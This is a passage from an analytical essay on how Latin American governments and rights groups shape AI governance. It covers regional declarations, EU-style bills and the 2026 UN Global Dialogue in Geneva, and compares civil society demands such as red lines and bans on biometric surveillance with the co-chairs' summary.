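Critics of ethical principles worry that governments adopt them in place of enforceable rights. The participants in Rio asked for human supervision of AI and a right to refuse its use, while the ministers in Santiago listed human oversight among the principles that policy should follow. If software denies someone a benefit, she can ask a judge to enforce a right, but she can usually only cite a principle in her complaint. Judges can use principles to interpret existing law, but they need some law to start from. The court that ordered Buenos Aires to disconnect its facial recognition system could do so because the city already had legal duties.

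The record shows no clear case of a government that was ready to legislate but signed a declaration instead, which is the evidence needed to show that principles have replaced rights. Peru passed a general AI law in July 2023, three months before the Santiago Declaration, and added rules on risky uses by regulation in 2025. El Salvador passed an AI law in 2025, less than two years after signing the declaration, mainly to promote the technology. A search found no regional count of binding AI laws for 2026, but there are many proposals. CELE (2025), a centre for the study of freedom of expression at Argentina's University of Palermo, began mapping binding and non-binding proposals because they were advancing so fast. It seems more likely that the declarations have had little effect on legislation in either direction.

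Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net after the Santo Domingo summit that progress should be judged by how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies, not by how many documents they produce. Two governments have taken early steps toward that. The Dominican government announced during the summit that it would soon issue a decree with a code of ethics for AI in the public sector, according to *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026). A decree could bind the agencies that buy AI, which would be more than any of the three summits has done. The Government of Aruba (2026) began drafting a national AI plan after attending. Both steps are clearly linked to the summit, but neither protects anyone yet.

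### Borrowing Europe's rules

Latin American legislators who want enforceable duties tend to look to the EU, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. Muñoz notes that a Brazilian bill also sorts systems by risk and requires impact assessments for the riskiest, and that bills in Argentina and Chile use similar categories. Niubox's *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (2025), a consultancy's survey of the region, also describes the global context as strongly influenced by the European law. The regional roadmap, by contrast, rests almost entirely on UNESCO's text, according to Muñoz.

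Muñoz thinks most of the region is not ready for the European model, though he does not object to it. He writes that the regional initiatives are mainly declarations and that there are no specialised institutions to supervise AI or check compliance. Technical staff and money are also short. He therefore wants governments to build institutions and skills before they adopt complex rules, and to use sandboxes to develop regulation with companies. In his paper, published by the Spanish foundation Fundación Carolina, he hopes for international collaboration and technology transfer but does not specifically ask Europe to help write or enforce the region's laws. Training for supervisors would fit his argument better than a model statute.

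His point about capacity is also the best reason to think that imported rules fit poorly. A duty to assess high-risk systems works only if someone can read the assessment and spot its flaws. Imported definitions can also leave gaps. The EU's law does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Emergency Aid may have relied on such software. If so, Brazil could copy the European definition and still miss one of the best-documented harms in the region.

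Regional rules would not necessarily fit better. The Latin American AI index that Muñoz cites puts Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in its top group for 2024, and Guatemala, Honduras and Bolivia in its lowest. A law designed around Chile's institutions could suit Honduras almost as poorly as one from Brussels. Chile and Uruguay were the first two chairs of the working group, so there is some risk that the region's plans reflect what its best-prepared governments can manage.

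Muñoz's order of work has a drawback: governments rarely fund a supervisor before a law requires one, and people keep using the systems in the meantime. Some duties do not need to wait. For example, a right to have an official reconsider a benefit that software refused requires clerks and a deadline, which even the least prepared governments on the index could provide.

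## Whether UN forums take up Latin American priorities

In October 2023, Chile's science minister hoped that Latin America could go to the UN as a bloc. The UN was then only starting to work out its role in AI governance. It has since produced an expert report and an agreement between governments, and set up a scientific panel and a yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Every country in the region could attend, so if the region's priorities made no progress there, lack of access cannot be the whole reason.

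### From an expert report to a yearly forum

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body of AI experts in 2023. Venturini delivered Derechos Digitales' comments at the Latin America and Caribbean session of the body's regional consultations on 21 May 2024 (Derechos Digitales, 2024). Later that year, the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found "a global governance deficit with respect to AI", with young institutions full of gaps and compliance that often depended on goodwill. Latin American rights groups would agree, but so would many people elsewhere, so the finding doesn't show that Venturini's comments influenced the report.

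Governments then adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, a UN agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create the Dialogue. The General Assembly set the terms in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution also created a scientific panel of forty experts, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report. The report informs the Dialogue but does not require anyone to act.

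| Step | Who decides | Who else has a say | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body, 2023–2024 | Experts | Groups at its consultations | Nobody |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Governments | Groups that governments consult | Governments, but only politically |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Governments in the General Assembly | Groups that governments consult | The UN, which had to set up the panel and the Dialogue |
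| Global Dialogue, from 2026 | Two co-chairs, who write the summary | Governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical experts | Nobody |

The co-chairs' summary is the Dialogue's main product. Governments do not negotiate it, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces its political weight. The lack of negotiation could hurt rights groups, because a government can ignore a summary it never agreed to, but it could also help them, because a government cannot remove sentences it dislikes.

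### What Derechos Digitales asked for

At the UN's consultation in March 2026, Paloma Lara Castro gave the organisation's fullest statement on the Dialogue. She wanted the Dialogue to be based on international human rights law, citing paragraph 55 of the Compact. She also wanted Global South groups to have a real say in what the Dialogue discusses and concludes, and not to attend just to make the meeting look representative. She listed topics including AI's effects on work, gender-based violence, the environmental footprint of data centres and the extraction of data from the South.

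Lara Castro's boldest request was for the Dialogue to help put repeated calls for bans and moratoria into practice. She noted that the General Assembly had already called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This is a good argument because governments would only have to apply a text they have adopted. But the text lets each government decide which systems cannot comply, and a government that films protesters with facial recognition cameras is unlikely to decide that its own cameras are among them.

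Two later documents on the organisation's website give more detail. In its April *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), Derechos Digitales asks the co-chairs to appoint someone from civil society to help them involve other groups before, during and after the meeting. This person could also help them draft the summary. Derechos Digitales recommends the NETmundial+10 guidelines on running multistakeholder processes, which came out of a 2024 meeting in São Paulo, so the region already has procedural guidance to offer the UN. In May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality, and for recommendations on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit.

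Human rights shared one of the Dialogue's four themes with transparency, accountability and human oversight. The theme came directly from resolution 79/325, so the rights groups can take little credit for its inclusion in 2026. Coalitions that include Derechos Digitales criticised the procedure in a joint account of the meeting published on 27 July. According to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*, they found few opportunities to engage directly with governments and thought the meeting had not sufficiently included the perspectives of women and Indigenous peoples.

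### Counting the region's seats

Latin America and the Caribbean has about 8 per cent of the world's people but 33 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, or 17 per cent. Egriselda López of El Salvador also co-chaired the Dialogue in 2026 with Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the two co-chairs for 2027. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as an effort to move away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. López said in Geneva that many countries had been eager to "finally have a say", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

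As co-chair, López, a Salvadoran diplomat, had half the responsibility for deciding what the summary would include, which was more than most countries had. But a co-chair is supposed to serve all the members, so the post did not give the region a second voice.

The scientific panel is harder to judge, because a search found no regional breakdown of its members. If its forty seats were divided among regions by number of countries, the region would have about seven, or about three if they were divided by population. Fewer than three would support the complaint about under-representation.

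The region fares worse outside the UN. González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, researchers at the Buenos Aires centre CELE, examined AI initiatives around the world and concluded in *Gobernanza global de la IA* (2025) that developing countries had played a limited part in them. They warn that the resulting rules may not suit those countries' needs. They also found that most initiatives concentrate on managing risks and put human rights second, and they expect the first binding laws to push later ones the same way.

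CELE takes the figures of 5 per cent of AI norms contributed by Latin America and 2 per cent by Africa from a brief written for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. Five per cent is not far below Latin America's share of the world's population. Africa has a far stronger complaint, since it has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The figures also do not show whether others shut a region out or its governments wrote few rules, nor do they measure how important each norm is. The EU's AI Act has probably influenced Latin American bills more than dozens of declarations have.

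Most of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, including nearly all the small Caribbean ones, do not belong to the G7, G20 or OECD. The G7 has no Latin American members, although France involved Brazil in the group's AI discussions in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The G20 includes Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Argentina, Brazil and Peru are not OECD members but support the AI principles it adopted in 2019, as González Mama and colleagues note.

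Technical standards bodies may matter more than any of these, because companies often build to their specifications. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper by organisations from the region, cites a 2025 Latin American index that found the region still had little presence in the main standards bodies, which reduced its influence over global rules. The paper lists some of the barriers that Lara and Venturini did not explain in their interview: the documents are almost all in English, the work is complex and takes years, and the countries that lead AI development can spend much more on it. A small grant that covers a two-day trip to Geneva cannot keep an engineer on a standards committee for five years.

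Latin America has plenty of seats at the UN but too few in the smaller groups and standards bodies. Lara and Venturini's complaint about "international decision-making forums" is right about those smaller groups and standards bodies, where more of the decisions are made.

### Ten demands and the summary

The position paper is the best available statement of what Latin American civil society wanted from Geneva. Thirty organisations and academic institutions contributed through a survey, a webinar and a meeting at the Santo Domingo summit in June 2026. Eighteen endorsed the final version, including Chile's national AI centre, Panama's IPANDETEC and Guatemala's Red Ciudadana. Seven of these are from Ecuador or the Dominican Republic, so the list is not a balanced sample of the region.

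Derechos Digitales did not endorse the paper, but it may have contributed, since the paper does not name all thirty contributors. The lack of an endorsement probably doesn't reflect a serious disagreement, because Lara Castro had asked for much the same things in March, including bans, real influence for civil society and attention to gender and the environment.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" they listed. The table compares the paper's ten main demands with those areas. The Dialogue does not adopt anything, so none of the demands counts as adopted.

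| Demand in the position paper | The co-chairs' four areas of convergence |
|---|---|
| Cooperation for technological sovereignty: regional computing, independent auditors, training, UNESCO's readiness assessment | Mentioned: computing power, skills and capacity, but not sovereignty or auditors |
| Connectivity, changes to work and digital literacy, with dedicated funding | Mentioned: connectivity, skills and investment, but not work or a dedicated fund |
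| Linguistic and cultural diversity as a right, and a fund for neglected languages | Mentioned: AI's cultural and linguistic implications, but no right or fund |
| Participation of civil society and academia as a binding condition | Mentioned: multistakeholder engagement, but nothing binding |
| Transparency, independent audits and human oversight | Absent |
| Binding treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention | Absent |
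| Red lines | Absent |
| Action on AI-assisted violence against women and children | Mentioned: protection of children, but not women |
| Environmental sustainability as a test of trustworthy AI | Absent |
| A UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights | Absent |

The co-chairs mention five of the demands among the points on which participants were converging and omit the other five. The rest of their summary may record some of the omitted demands as participants' opinions. The omission of transparency and human oversight is the most surprising, because resolution 79/325 had put both on the agenda.

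The co-chairs' summary includes some of the organisations' demands, but without the parts that would have required anyone to spend money or give up power. The organisations asked for a fund for Indigenous and creole languages, partly paid for by the companies that build the leading models. The co-chairs recorded only that AI has linguistic implications, which hardly anyone disputes. Most of the demands left out of the summary would restrict what governments and companies may do, or create an official to investigate them.

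The red lines matter most for people in the region. The paper lists seven, including one on remote biometric identification in public spaces, which would cover the facial recognition system in Buenos Aires. Another covers any system that decides on social benefits without meaningful human oversight or a way to appeal, both of which Brazil's Emergency Aid lacked. The organisations were asking the UN to prohibit two practices that had already been used on Latin Americans.

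The joint account that Derechos Digitales helped bring about through its coalitions also called for the co-chairs' summary to include prohibitions. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, these would cover mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The last prohibition would interest people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks. The position paper gives priority to harms that are already happening, though it does not ignore the risks of the most advanced models. Prohibitions would have served people with either concern, but the co-chairs' four areas of convergence include none.

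The demands that governments also made did better. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary stresses that developing countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as access to it. The ministers in Santiago had said something similar in 2023. But African and Asian governments also want computing power and skills, so the summary would probably have included this point even if no Latin American had spoken.

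### When governments and rights groups want different things

Before the meeting, the United Nations announced, "For the first time, every country has a seat at the table of AI." Delegations from 163 countries came. This is a fair answer to the complaint about representation for Latin American governments, as Lara and Venturini would have to concede, but a poor one for civil society. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part, including companies and universities, but that does not mean they helped decide what the meeting concluded.

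Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis of TEDIC makes this point more forcefully than Lara and Venturini do. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, she calls civil society's participation in AI governance "largely symbolic" and recalls that the summits in Paris and India kept such groups away from the negotiating tables. She proposes regional meetings before each Dialogue with real power over its agenda, testimony from communities in their own languages, and confidential channels for organisations that face repression. Power over the agenda would matter most, because the four themes and their connection to the resolution were already settled by the time groups reached Geneva.

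She also writes that genuine participation will inevitably cause discomfort. The governments in Geneva had reason to feel uncomfortable, because Latin American governments and rights groups have different priorities. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the meeting, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's large bloc of developing countries. Uruguay belongs to that bloc, but its own statement, like those of the EU and Australia, called for AI grounded in international human rights law. On Derechos Digitales' first demand, Uruguay was therefore closer to the EU than to the Group of 77 and China.

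Agustina Del Campo, who directs CELE, argues in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (Del Campo, 2025) that human rights law gives every country a common language for dealing with new technology. The treaties most countries have signed do provide one, but many governments chose not to use it in Geneva. Lawyers writing on EJIL: Talk! conclude that countries disagree about the need for a rights-based approach. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who treats "the Global South" as a single voice.

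Latin American governments also disagree with one another. In November 2024, the heads of G20 parliaments adopted a declaration calling for more cooperation on AI for sustainable development. Argentina dissociated itself from the declaration and has since stayed out of the Ibero-American alliance. The position paper cites a 2026 index of AI and democratic values that gives Uruguay 10 points and Venezuela 3. But the same index raises concerns about facial recognition in Uruguay, Argentina and the Dominican Republic. A ban on such systems would therefore be unwelcome to some governments that otherwise score well.

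These disagreements between governments weaken Lara and Venturini's argument less than they may seem to, because Lara and Venturini credit civil society, not governments, with leading on AI's effects, and rights groups are no less expert when governments disagree. But the disagreements do weaken the case for more seats as a remedy. If the region gained ten more places for diplomats, some would argue for Derechos Digitales' priorities and others against them.

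### Decisions made elsewhere

The hardest objection for Lara and Venturini is that the Dialogue may not matter much to the people who build AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum. In September 2026, researchers and company executives were publicly disputing whether AI development should slow down, but a delegate from Honduras to the Dialogue has no means of making Anthropic or Alibaba do so.

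Child protection shows how a subject can advance when powerful countries already support it. It stood out in the co-chairs' summary, and the G7 made commitments on it the same summer, including measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Latin American organisations had included violence against women in the same demand, but the four areas of convergence do not mention it.

Lara and Venturini anticipate part of this objection when they blame the uneven willingness of states and companies to listen, but they do not explain what would make a company in California more willing. The UN's best contribution may be practical. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! think access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Shared computing would help a university in Quito even if the G7 ignored it, but it would not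 advance the demand for red lines.

The next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, will offer more to influence than the Geneva session did, because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. In March 2026 Lara Castro had asked the UN to consider other cities because she feared that the migration situation in the United States would undermine inclusive participation. A rights group that cannot get its delegate a visa will be unable to send that person to the session.
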